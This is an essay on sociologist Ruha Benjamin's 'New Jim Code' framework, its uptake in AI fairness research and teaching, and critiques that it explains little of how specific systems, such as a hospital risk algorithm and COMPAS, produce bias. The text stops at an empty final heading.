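# Ruha Benjamin's influence on AI ethics and the criticisms of her approach

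## What Benjamin argues about race and technology

Ruha Benjamin (born 1978) is a sociologist and a professor of African American studies at Princeton University. She studies how science, medicine and technology affect racial inequality. Her books include *People's Science* (2013), on stem cell research, *Race After Technology* (2019), *Viral Justice* (2022) and *Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024). *Race After Technology* introduced her best-known idea, the "New Jim Code", which refers to technology that reproduces racial inequality while appearing neutral.

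The book is most relevant to fairness research, the study of discrimination and accountability in automated systems, much of which is presented at the FAccT conference. People who worry about AI often distinguish present harms, such as hiring software that ranks Black applicants lower, from catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Benjamin writes mostly about present harms. Her critics say she explains too little about how particular systems produce bias, and that she dismisses catastrophic risk.

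### The New Jim Code

In the book's introduction, *The New Jim Code*, Benjamin (2019) defines the title term as "the employment of new technologies that reflect and reproduce existing inequities" but that people promote and perceive as "more objective or progressive than the discriminatory systems of a previous era." A technology has to meet both parts of the definition, so software that reproduced inequality with nobody vouching for its fairness would be discriminatory but not an example of the New Jim Code. The reputation for fairness matters to Benjamin because it makes discrimination harder to challenge, since there is no longer simply a racist boss or banker to report.

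Benjamin's term "the New Jim Code" adapts the title of *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's book about American prisons. "Jim Crow" was a character in a minstrel show of 1832 and later became shorthand for legal segregation in the US South between the 1890s and the 1950s. Alexander argues that mass imprisonment rebuilt a racial caste system without mentioning race. In her account, the state labels people as criminals, a disproportionate number of them Black, and the law then allows discrimination against anyone with that label. Benjamin builds on Alexander's account of the shift from openly racial rules to officially colorblind ones and asks what happens when software does the sorting.

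Benjamin gives a low-tech example. The first Trump administration proposed that people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans, should have to work to keep it, and some Republican-controlled states found a way to exempt areas of high unemployment. The exemption does not mention race, but it would cover poor White people in rural areas and not Black city residents, who tend to live near wealthier suburbs that lower the local unemployment rate. Where someone lives is a proxy for race here, a measurable stand-in for it. Software can also use proxies. Benjamin points out that Netflix does not need to ask viewers their race, because their viewing history is enough to predict who will click on a poster that features Black actors.

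Benjamin differs from Alexander on one point, arguing that the New Jim Code does not have to be colorblind. The Russian company NTech Lab, for example, advertised software that recognizes ethnicity from faces. In such cases, the claim to fairness rests on the idea that measuring difference scientifically must be better than crude human prejudice.

Benjamin writes that the "animating force" of the New Jim Code is that designers build judgments into a system, starting with the choice of which problem to solve, but treat its racist results as coming from outside the design. Racism, she argues, ends up "magnified and buried under layers of digital denial."

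In *Engineered Inequity*, Benjamin (2019) argues that technology can be racist even when its programmers are not. She is responding to the linguist John McWhorter, who wrote in *Time* magazine that machines cannot be racist because they have neither brains nor intentions. Benjamin replies that scholars of race have long rejected intent as the test of racism. Her example is an insurance adjuster who puts credit scores into a formula, perhaps without any ill will. US housing and economic policy deliberately concentrated wealth in White hands, and a calculation that ignores this history can perpetuate its effects. Benjamin doubts that a more diverse staff would solve the problem, because a Black programmer under the same commercial pressures might well write the same software.

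Benjamin argues that the ordinary pursuit of objectivity, efficiency and profit is enough to produce technology that discriminates by race. She retells a story from a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri, the company's voice assistant. The team was working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and when the employee asked about African American English, the boss answered that Apple products were for the premium market. The story is one person's recollection, but it shows the kind of decision she has in mind. She sees a similar logic in organizations that automate decisions to cut costs and then advertise the change as a cure for prejudice: "Profit maximization, in short, is rebranded as bias minimization." She calls such products technical fixes, meaning tools offered as solutions to social problems.

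### Four forms

Benjamin divides the New Jim Code into four forms and gives each a chapter.

Benjamin uses "engineered inequity" to describe technology that explicitly works to amplify hierarchies of race, class and gender. Her first example is Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest judged by software. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries submitted selfies. The organizers had trained the software on prelabeled photographs, and it assessed contestants on wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin color, age and other features. Of the 44 winners, 38 were White, and only one finalist had visibly dark skin. The contest is a slightly odd example of "engineered" inequity because the organizers professed dismay at the results. But they did set out to rank human faces, and Benjamin argues that the ranking reflected preferences in the training data.

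Default discrimination arises when developers ignore the social and historical setting of their work. In *Default Discrimination*, Benjamin (2019) describes Google Maps directing a driver in Brooklyn to turn onto "Malcolm Ten Boulevard," a street named for Malcolm X. Programmers had worked hard to make computers read an X as a Roman numeral, so the mistake was technically an achievement. Benjamin thinks it shows whose concerns the designers had in mind, and she argues that glitches are evidence of how a system works. A mispronounced street name does little damage, but she finds the same neglect in predictive policing programs, which she would rather call "crime production algorithms." These programs send officers to neighborhoods based on records that reflect where officers already patrolled.

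Coded exposure concerns whom a technology makes visible, and on what terms. Benjamin (2019) recounts in *Coded Exposure* that from the 1950s to the 1990s, Kodak produced "Shirley cards," reference pictures of a White woman that set the standard for exposing film, and darker faces came out underexposed. A photographer could add light for a single Black sitter, but that was much harder with a racially mixed group, and once schools desegregated, Black parents objected to blurry yearbook pictures. The industry took full notice only when makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that photographs did not show the browns of their products accurately. Being clearly visible could be worse than being underexposed. In apartheid South Africa, Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash, which helped it take good pictures of Black people for the passbooks that restricted their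 movement.

Technological benevolence covers products that promise to remedy bias or injustice. One that fits this description is Promise, a start-up backed by the rapper Jay-Z, which Benjamin (2019) discusses in the book's last chapter, *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*. Promise addresses a real problem: many people sit in jail before trial because they cannot afford bail. A county can spend up to $200 a day to hold someone, and Promise can charge $17 to track the person by app and GPS instead. Benjamin grants that this is arguably better than jail, but she objects that tracking also makes it cheaper and easier to send people back for technical violations, and that it is hard to oppose because it is presented as humane.

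Benjamin does not sharply separate the four forms. She places them on a spectrum from the obvious to the oblivious, calls the differences partly "an artifact of marketing," and says she is more interested in connections than comparisons. Some critics count this looseness against the scheme. All four forms are sold with the same claims that the software is impartial, treats people as individuals, ranks them on merit, and predicts the future.

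The looseness is partly a choice of method. Benjamin calls her approach "race critical code studies," which combines critical race studies with the sociology of science and technology. She treats race itself as a kind of technology, a tool that people made to sort other people. From the anthropologist John L. Jackson she borrows "thin description," which gives up trying to know a subject completely and instead follows links across many areas. This is why the book discusses advertisements, sitcoms and overheard remarks alongside scientific studies.

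### How past behavior gets into the results

Two of those studies appear in the introduction, and both concern names. Benjamin begins with an older job-market experiment in which applicants with White-sounding first names got 50 percent more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. That advantage was equivalent to about eight years of work experience.

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published a test of what a popular algorithm had picked up from human writing on the internet. The algorithm represents each word by the other words that tend to appear around it, so words that people use in similar ways end up close together in a mathematical space. This makes it possible to measure whether a set of names lies nearer to pleasant or unpleasant words. White-sounding names lay nearer the pleasant words and Black-sounding names nearer the unpleasant ones, much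 as psychologists had found in people. The algorithm picked up this bias from the text, without anyone programming a rule about race. The study measured associations between words and did not examine hiring decisions. Benjamin made the connection to hiring software.

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, began her research after she searched for her own name on Google and got results suggesting that she had a criminal record. She then compared names, and in 2013 she reported that Black names brought up advertisements about arrest records much more often than White names did. Sweeney measured how often the advertisements appeared. To explain why they appeared, Benjamin relies on danah boyd and M. C. Elish of the Data & Society Research Institute, who argue that Google's system was optimizing for the patterns of past clicks.

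Suppose an advertiser supplies two wordings, one that mentions arrests and one that does not, and the system at first shows each of them half the time. If users click on the arrest wording more often when the name sounds Black, the system will start to show that wording more often with such names to everyone, including people who would never have clicked on it. The prejudice of some earlier users then affects what all later users see, even though no one ever enters a person's race.

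*American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI* (Ong, 2026) describes a lecture at the Singapore Writers Festival on November 22, 2026, in which Benjamin still argued this way, returning to the British exam dispute of 2020. The pandemic had stopped students from sitting their A levels, the school-leaving exams that determine university places, so the authorities used a predictive algorithm to grade them. Students from working-class and more diverse schools got lower grades than their wealthier, whiter counterparts, and demonstrations followed. Benjamin told the audience that the algorithm was "reflecting and reproducing existing forms of inequity," which repeats her 2019 definition nearly word for word. Rich and poor schools also get different results in ordinary years, so the strength of the example depends on whether an algorithm should apply that existing gap to individual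 students who never had the chance to sit the exam.

In the same lecture she attacked technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. She finds this belief both in films such as *The Terminator* and in Silicon Valley's optimism. She thinks it suits technology leaders for the public to believe that AI has a will of its own. Elsewhere she calls these leaders and the thinkers they favor the "artificial intelligentsia".

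### Abolitionist tools

If people shape technology, they can also refuse it or build something else. The book's subtitle, *Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code*, refers to ways of doing both. The word "abolitionist" comes from the movement against slavery by way of today's prison abolition movement, which wants to shift money from policing and jails to schools, jobs and mental health care. Benjamin stresses that abolition means building new systems as well as ending harmful ones. A tool in her sense can be software, an audit, a workshop or a story.

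Benjamin's main software example is Appolition, an app that turns users' spare change into bail money. The developer Kortney Ziegler launched it with Tiffany Mikell in 2017. Bail goes back to the depositor when a case ends, so the same money can free another person. By the time Benjamin wrote, Appolition had raised $230,000, and the local groups it funded had freed more than 65 people. Promise also uses an app to get people out of jail before trial. Benjamin distinguishes it from Appolition because it works with law enforcement and extends supervision into everyday life, while Appolition does not monitor the people it helps free.

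Benjamin asks designers to slow down and to put equity ahead of efficiency. In 2019, her practical model for this was OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had said that it would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was safety-conscious and shared its values, because developers racing each other tend to neglect safety. Benjamin added that they neglect justice too.

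She also wants audits of new and existing systems and insists that they be independent and enforceable, because the public can't use internal and secret reviews to hold a company to account. One question she takes from boyd and Elish for these audits is when an AI system should be used at all. She wants datasets to come with information about where they came from, what they are good for and how biased they are, and she imagines an "equity" label like the organic label on food. Scrutiny has to continue after release, because a machine learning system can become more discriminatory as it interacts with people.

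Her demands on the public are more political. She wants communities to have a say in how institutions collect and use data, and points to workshops in Detroit that explain technology to residents so that they can question decisions based on it. She thinks individual rights do not go far enough. The European Union's data protection law lets people object to the processing of their data, but it exempts authorities investigating or preventing crime, and members of a heavily policed group who opt out may look suspicious for doing so. She calls for solidarity instead, partly because a technology that harms one group now may reach others later. In 2000 a young mother on welfare told the researcher Virginia Eubanks, "You should pay attention to what happens to us. You're next." The woman said caseworkers were tracking people's spending through their benefit cards.

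Benjamin does not expect evidence alone to persuade people. She cites a Stanford study in which people who saw statistics on racial disparities in policing and imprisonment became more punitive and less supportive of reform. This is partly why she counts art and satire among the abolitionist tools. One of her favorite examples is a parody of predictive policing that maps the city blocks where financial crime is likely to occur. Its makers were also developing a face recognition program to identify the culprits, using 7,000 LinkedIn photographs of corporate executives. The resulting average face of a criminal was White and male.

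## How her ideas spread through research, teaching and public debate

How much Benjamin has influenced AI ethics depends on what people did with her work, since researchers can cite a book without using its ideas and students can be assigned a book and later ignore it. Some researchers cited her work in passing, while others turned the New Jim Code into a research method. Other people assigned it to students, or gave Benjamin prizes and invitations. A fairly simple test of her influence on a research paper is how much of its argument would remain without her work.

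### Research papers

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argued in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness research goes wrong when it treats race as a fixed attribute of a person. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the dispute that followed became the best-known debate in the field. When Hanna and colleagues asked how the county had decided each defendant's race, ProPublica's Jeff Larson did not know.

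"Race" can mean the group a person identifies with, the box they tick on a form, or the race that strangers see, and these can differ for the same person. What strangers see may matter more in a study of discrimination, while self-identification may matter more in a study of voting.

Like Benjamin, Hanna and colleagues treat race as something people made, but they take their list of the dimensions of race from the sociologist Wendy Roth and their account of race as a political project from Michael Omi and Howard Winant. Their main argument doesn't depend on Benjamin's work, which they use to support their reply to Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes. Benthall and Haynes had proposed replacing official racial categories with "race-like" ones that software would infer from data. Hanna and colleagues answer that people would read the new categories as race anyway, and they cite Benjamin and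 the media scholar Wendy Chun for the idea that race operates both with technology and as technology. They also borrow Benjamin's word "overserved" to describe most of the people in their own research community.

Dancy and Saucier (2021) rely on her even less in *AI and Blackness*. They argue that AI ethics has to go beyond biased outputs and examine the idea of the human that designers take for granted. As an example, they examined ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words, whose makers had already tried to remove bias. The term for a Black man was still more related to less-than-human concepts, although the database held only six links for that term, compared with 41 for a White man. They draw their theory largely from Sylvia Wynter and Frantz Fanon. Benjamin appears in a string of citations and in a parenthesis about design as a "colonizing project."

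Her term is much more central to Elsafoury and Abercrombie's *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (2023). (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) They open with Benjamin's definition, extend it from race to all marginalized groups, and trace the origins of bias in language software in two ways. The first follows the stages of building the software, such as designing the research and selecting the training data. The second, which they call the "Jim Code perspective," lists five social causes: lack of context, creativity, accountability, diversity and public awareness. They then match the technical faults to the social causes.

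Hate speech detectors sometimes flag harmless posts just because they mention a marginalized group. The technical explanation is that the hateful examples in the training data mentioned such groups too often. Elsafoury and Abercrombie also ask why researchers used that data. They answer that most of the researchers came from non-marginalized backgrounds and did not know enough about who had written the text or whom it left out.

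This paper owes its title and half its structure to Benjamin, so it is a real case of adoption. However, Benjamin's four forms classify technologies, while Elsafoury and Abercrombie list five causes, which they assembled from her book and several others, especially Meredith Broussard's *More Than a Glitch*. They also loosen her definition of the Jim Code to new discrimination that builds on older discrimination. Benjamin makes a reputation for fairness a condition, but they treat it only as a result of poor public awareness. Their method, a review of published work, is better at organizing findings than at testing them. It cannot measure how much of a fault came from each cause, and "lack of context" is broad enough to fit nearly any fault.

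Researchers were still using the book in 2026. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), presented at the FAccT conference, makes a case against facial recognition that does not depend on error rates. A surveillance image starts as about 2 million pixel values. The software finds a face, marks five landmarks on it, warps it into a standard pose of 12,544 pixels and converts that into 512 numbers. It then compares those numbers with another face's to produce a single similarity score, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold.

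The paper argues that institutions do harm when they treat the numbers as the person's identity and trust them over people who know the person's face, and that better accuracy would not change this. Its central concept, "computational epistemicide," extends the work of the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro. Benjamin's argument about supposedly neutral technology forms part of the paper's case for abolition, but does not supply its method. Da Hora holds that no audit could make this kind of identification legitimate, a stricter position than that of Benjamin's own book, which asks for independent audits as well as refusal.

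The idea now also circulates without the term. *Equity Bias* (2026), a framework for AI design, lists Benjamin's book among its references and criticizes systems that "quietly reproduce existing inequalities under the banner of objectivity." This is similar in meaning to her definition, but by 2026 many people could have written it without reading her.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, Watson-Daniels (2024) wanted to connect fairness research with scholarship on racism, and found the two still mostly disconnected. Watson-Daniels considered using the New Jim Code but chose a different approach, explaining that Benjamin's book is influential in sociology but that its central ideas are "non-trivial" to turn into concrete scientific questions, partly because it covers so many technologies.

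Watson-Daniels instead draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who describes four habits of argument that make racial inequality look reasonable. One of them, naturalization, attributes segregated neighborhoods to people's preference for living among their own and leaves out the history of discriminatory housing policy. A reader can look for this argument in a particular paper. The New Jim Code is harder to use this way, and a fairness researcher who finds it persuasive may still not know how to apply it.

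### Teaching

Universities that adopted the whole book are easier to find. Howard University's *Common text for the Freshman Seminar* shows that the historically Black university in Washington, D.C., used it in 2022 as the shared text for first-year students. Case Western Reserve University in Ohio made it the common reading for undergraduates who entered in 2023. The announcement, *Common reading tackles technology’s troubles with bias* (2023), connected the choice to ChatGPT, which had come out a few months earlier. Daniel Goldmark, the music professor who chaired the selection committee, said the book shows how people in every field, technical or not, can "recognize the ethical and social justice dimensions of what they do."

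Case Western Reserve University also invited Benjamin to speak at its fall convocation. Its *Ruha Benjamin* page offers materials that the writing program put together for instructors of first-year seminars and other writing courses. So the book reached students who would never take a computing course, as well as future engineers before they had chosen a major.

The place of *Race After Technology* in computing courses varies. A technology ethics course in spring 2024 included a session titled *Race After Technology* and assigned the book, with *Algorithms of Oppression*, Safiya Noble's 2018 study of racism in search results, as optional reading. The *Resources* page for a fall 2026 computer science course at Wellesley College lists Benjamin and Noble under "Additional Resources." The main readings are two technical textbooks and Verity Harding's *AI Needs You*.

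The Wellesley arrangement may be the more typical one. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 syllabuses from 16 US institutions, for courses on fairness and ethics in AI and related areas of computing. The most common main text was Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, used in four courses, followed by *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan in three, and Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* in two. Benjamin's work was not among the most common main texts, but it may well have been among the supplementary and weekly readings, where Andrews and colleagues found most of the authors from marginalized backgrounds.

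The sample is small and came from web searches and volunteers, so a handful of other syllabuses could have changed the order. The researchers also had a language model analyze the syllabuses, but it miscounted some and invented others, so they checked its counts by hand. They themselves cite Benjamin's *Viral Justice* when defining justice, one of the topics the courses covered least.

Some calls to teach engineers about race do not draw on Benjamin's work. Korn (2021), in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, proposed "critical tech ethics," which would put race at the center of ethics training for computer scientists. Korn examined ten undergraduate syllabuses from a public list compiled in 2018 and found that eight gave no class session to race and two gave it one session each. One of the eight covered the extinction of humanity by robots. Korn wants computer science departments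 to require training in critical race theory, funders to ask applicants about the racial implications of their proposals, and employers to mention such training in job advertisements. These proposals fit Benjamin's views, but Korn builds on legal scholars such as Kimberlé Crenshaw and Derrick Bell, and the article's reference list includes Noble but not Benjamin. The syllabuses are not evidence against Benjamin's influence, because the list dates from the year before her book.

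A syllabus records what a teacher chose, but it is weak evidence of what students learned and even weaker evidence of what they later built. To show that the book changed engineering practice, researchers would have to follow students who had read it and compare their decisions at work with those of similar students who had not. Korn, like Andrews and colleagues, studied documents, so their results cannot show whether it did.

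### Prizes and invitations

According to a guide from Case Western's Kelvin Smith Library, *Race After Technology* won the Oliver Cromwell Cox Book Award for antiracist scholarship and the Brooklyn Public Library's nonfiction prize in 2020. That same year, the Marguerite Casey Foundation named Benjamin to its first group of Freedom Scholars. *Viral Justice* won the Stowe Prize in 2023. Benjamin received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2024 and gave the Tanner Lectures in 2025. These honors come from sociologists, a public library, foundations and the humanities, which fits Watson-Daniels's remark about where the book has had its influence.

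The computing world has mostly offered Benjamin a platform. She gave an invited talk in 2020 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Microsoft Research hosted her lecture *The New Jim Code* in a series on race and technology, alongside speakers such as Lisa Nakamura and André Brock. Bowdoin College's *Ruha Benjamin Reimagines Technology, Shares Ideas for Dismantling Discriminatory Design* (2023) describes her visit as part of the tenth anniversary of the college's digital and computational studies program. A computer science professor introduced her and called her books "powerful, hopeful, and even practical."

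These invitations show that people who build or teach technology wanted to hear her, but they are weak evidence of anything more, since a company can host a critic without changing its products. Benjamin's own account of technological benevolence gives a reason for caution, because an organization can gain a reputation for fairness without becoming fairer.

Benjamin is also the founding director of the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab at Princeton, named for the journalist who documented lynchings in the American South. The lab puts her call for abolitionist tools into practice by bringing students and community organizations together on data projects.

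### What belongs to Benjamin

By 2019, the argument that algorithms can discriminate was already familiar. O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and ProPublica's investigation both came out in 2016. Noble's book and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, on software in public services, followed in 2018. *Gender Shades*, published the same year by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial facial analysis software performed especially poorly on darker-skinned women. FAccT first met in February 2018. In his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action*, Ben Green credits the public's change of mind to ProPublica and to popular books about child welfare, online search and hiring, which are subjects covered by Eubanks, Noble and O'Neil.

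Buolamwini and Gebru grouped faces by skin tone because racial labels are unstable. Hanna and colleagues credit Buolamwini's work with a "marked shift" in the field toward grouping people by visible traits. They do not credit Benjamin with a comparable change, though they were writing within months of her book's publication.

Some ideas that readers associate with Benjamin have other sources. Chun published an essay on race as technology in 2009. Other people also advocated abolitionist thinking about algorithms. J. Khadijah Abdurahman, for example, argued in 2019 that the people most affected should reject caging human beings at all, not just contest how an algorithm defines protected groups. The evidence Benjamin presents is also often other people's. Elsafoury and Abercrombie cite her for the failure of facial recognition on darker skin, and for a pledge against misuse of the technology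 that no major company would sign. The pledge came from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. A count of citations to Benjamin would therefore include many that should be credited to the people whose findings she gathered.

Gathering these examples was still a contribution, and probably what made the book attractive to first-year programs. It gave students a single argument, with a memorable name, that covered film chemistry, street names, job applications and bail apps. The name is also the easiest part of her influence to trace, because anyone who writes "Jim Code" got it from Benjamin, directly or indirectly.

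The claim behind the name is harder to attribute to Benjamin alone. Noble and O'Neil also attacked the belief that algorithms are neutral. Benjamin went further by making that belief part of the definition of the problem, tracing the problem back to Jim Crow, and extending the suspicion to products sold as cures for bias. A paper that uses those points draws specifically on her work, but the general claim that algorithms can be racist could have come from any of half a dozen people.

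## The charge that the work does not explain how bias arises

Watson-Daniels found it hard to turn the New Jim Code into concrete scientific questions. Inga Luchs, who studies machine learning from a technical perspective, criticizes the work more strongly in *From biased robots to race as technology*, a review of *Race After Technology*. Luchs accepts that software can discriminate, but thinks the book explains too little about how particular systems work, and therefore about how to redesign them.

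### The four forms and the reviewers

Benjamin's four forms are the closest the book comes to a diagnosis, but a label that explains bias should indicate the cause of a disparity or its remedy. Learning that an infection is bacterial rather than viral helps a doctor choose a treatment, because antibiotics work only on bacteria. It is much less clear what an engineer should do after learning that a program is a case of "default discrimination."

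Even sympathetic readers can find the forms hard to apply. A friendly review from the African American Intellectual History Society, also titled *Race After Technology*, discusses an automated passport photo checker that rejected a Black woman's picture because it mistook her afro for a dark background. The reviewer calls this "engineered inequity," but also writes that the checker was meant to improve processing for everyone, not to amplify hierarchies, which sounds more like default discrimination. The label doesn't change the repair, which would presumably start with testing the checker on a wider range of faces.

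Luchs objects to Benjamin's use of the word "robot" for any machine that performs a task, simple or complex, which leads her to discuss a beauty contest judged by machine learning alongside the autocorrection in a text editor. Luchs thinks this hides how the systems differ and makes machines sound like independent agents, an impression Benjamin wants to dispel.

Luchs also uses Wendy Chun's work to show what a more technical account could offer. Chun argues that machine learning often relies on homophily, the assumption that similar people belong together, and that this produces segregation in online networks. A designer who knows this can ask what a system would look like if it started from difference instead. Benjamin calls for community involvement in design, but Luchs finds little in the book about what the redesigned technology would be.

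Other reviewers are milder. *The Ghost in the Machine*, an otherwise admiring review in The Nation, says the many secondary sources can make the book feel "more like a literature review than a focused thesis." Longworth, reviewing it for *Science & Technology Studies*, finds few new concepts apart from the New Jim Code and warns that the subtitle may disappoint readers who expect concrete instructions. In the book's defense, Longworth argues that a general list of fixes would soon be out of date if the New Jim Code keeps changing shape.

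### The hospital algorithm

The best test of whether Benjamin's ideas can explain a particular bias comes from a study published after her book, later in 2019. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It is the best test because the researchers could see what outsiders rarely can: the data that went into the software, the quantity it predicted, the scores it gave and what later happened to the patients. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, now assign the study to data science students at New York University.

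The care programs gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They were expensive, so the software ranked patients by expected need. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enroll them. The software used a year of insurance records, including age, diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race.

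Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

The reason was that the software predicted next year's medical spending, and the health systems treated this as a prediction of illness. Spending is a plausible proxy, since sicker people generally need more care. But Black patients had medical costs $1,801 lower per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost had to understate Black patients' needs. The software did predict costs well. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White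 patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only whether it predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found almost nothing wrong.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Doctors could use their own judgment about patients below the automatic threshold, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those actually enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the program had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

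Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost and 26.7 percent in the one that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the first.

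The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They tested this on existing records and did not measure whether patients got healthier.

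The case could fit three of the four forms. The developers overlooked unequal access to care, as in default discrimination. The software failed to make sick Black patients visible, which resembles coded exposure. The program offered extra help to people who needed it, so it is arguably technological benevolence too. But none of these labels would have led anyone to the spending variable, and the repair was to replace that variable.

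### Benjamin's commentary

*Assessing risk, automating racism*, Benjamin's article about the study in the same issue of *Science*, describes the mechanism correctly and praises the researchers for finding it. She also explains that work like hers seldom finds such mechanisms because most analysts have no access to proprietary algorithms and so "cannot typically identify the precise mechanisms that produce disparate outcomes." This is a good answer to the suggestion that she doesn't care about mechanisms. But it also means conceding much of the criticism, because the missing explanation came from researchers who had the data and not from the New Jim Code.

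She then asks why Black patients cost less. She imagines a modern risk tool assessing Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with cancer in 1951. Because hospitals have spent less on Black patients, the tool underestimates her needs, the hospital discharges her, and she dies. The real Lacks also died, after treatment in a segregated ward. Benjamin uses the comparison to argue that apparently neutral institutions use the records of openly racist ones as training data.

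Benjamin also criticizes the study's language. Obermeyer and colleagues had written that "something about the interactions of Black patients with the health care system" reduces their use of care. Benjamin replies that the cause is structural and interpersonal racism, and that the problem is medicine's lack of trustworthiness rather than patients' lack of trust. In her view, it is more accurate to say that Black patients are "valued less" than that they "cost less."

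Obermeyer and colleagues explain how a gap in spending became a gap in risk scores, while Benjamin wants to explain the gap in spending. Changing what the algorithm predicts can correct the scores without changing the $1,801 difference in spending, so a hospital that did nothing else would have a fairer algorithm but the same unequal care. Benjamin is right that the word "bias" can draw attention away from the unequal care.

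But her account of the spending gap is less precise than the evidence she is commenting on. The researchers list several possible causes, including transportation, the demands of work and child care, discrimination by doctors, and distrust. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Each cause suggests a different response, so a hospital that wanted to close the gap would need to know how much each contributes. Calling all of them racism may be historically accurate, but it does not help the hospital decide which response to choose.

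### COMPAS and the arithmetic of errors

The debate over COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants, raises the same question about causes. Benjamin quotes ProPublica's finding that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. She traces this disparity to the questionnaire behind the score. It covers criminal history, education, work, finances and neighborhood, and racism affects all of these. In her view, the survey therefore measures how much racism has damaged a person's prospects, even though it has no question about race.

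But unequal error rates can have a simpler source. Suppose Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in Group A and 200 in Group B will reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 75 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 120 |
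| Others the tool flags | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway. It is four times as high in Group A, although the tool is equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups and a flag is equally reliable in both. The general relationship is:

false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

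Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If two groups have the same v and s but different p, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender.

The tool could equalize the false-positive rates, but only by doing worse on another measure. To bring Group A's rate down to 5 percent while keeping flags 75 percent reliable, it could flag no more than 100 people in that group. It would then find 75 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 300.

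The real dispute over COMPAS was similar. As Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain in a paper that Stoyanovich and Wood also assign, ProPublica showed that COMPAS made different kinds of errors for Black and White defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the scores were calibrated: people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Other researchers then proved that a tool cannot generally meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

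So a gap in false positives does not by itself show that a questionnaire, or any other part of the design, treats one group worse. Nor does the arithmetic show that COMPAS is fair. It does not settle whether it is worse to detain someone who would not have reoffended or to release someone who will, or whether a court should lock people up on the basis of a prediction at all. These are moral questions, and people who agree on every number in the table can still answer them differently.

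The arithmetic also depends on the numbers of reoffenders, which Benjamin does not take as given. She argues that a prediction that matches the current crime rate is "still unjust," because the crime rate is a product of selective policing. Courts and companies see only recorded offenses, so the 500 and the 200 could come from two groups that reoffend equally often if the police catch more of the offenders in one.

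This is a strong reply to the arithmetic. The hospital software was calibrated for cost, which was the wrong thing to predict, and COMPAS may be calibrated for recorded crime, which may also be wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues draw this parallel, noting that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which reflects heavier scrutiny of some groups. They could check spending against blood tests and diagnoses, but it is much harder to find a measure of crime that does not depend on the police, and without one nobody can say how much of the gap between 500 and 200 is real.

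Benjamin instead compares predictions with each group's share of the population, a standard fairness researchers call demographic parity. In the example, it would require the tool to flag equal numbers from both groups, instead of 400 and 160. That makes sense if the recorded difference comes entirely from policing. If part of the difference is real, the tool would have to treat people with the same risk differently depending on their group, a drawback Benjamin does not discuss.

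### What kind of book it is

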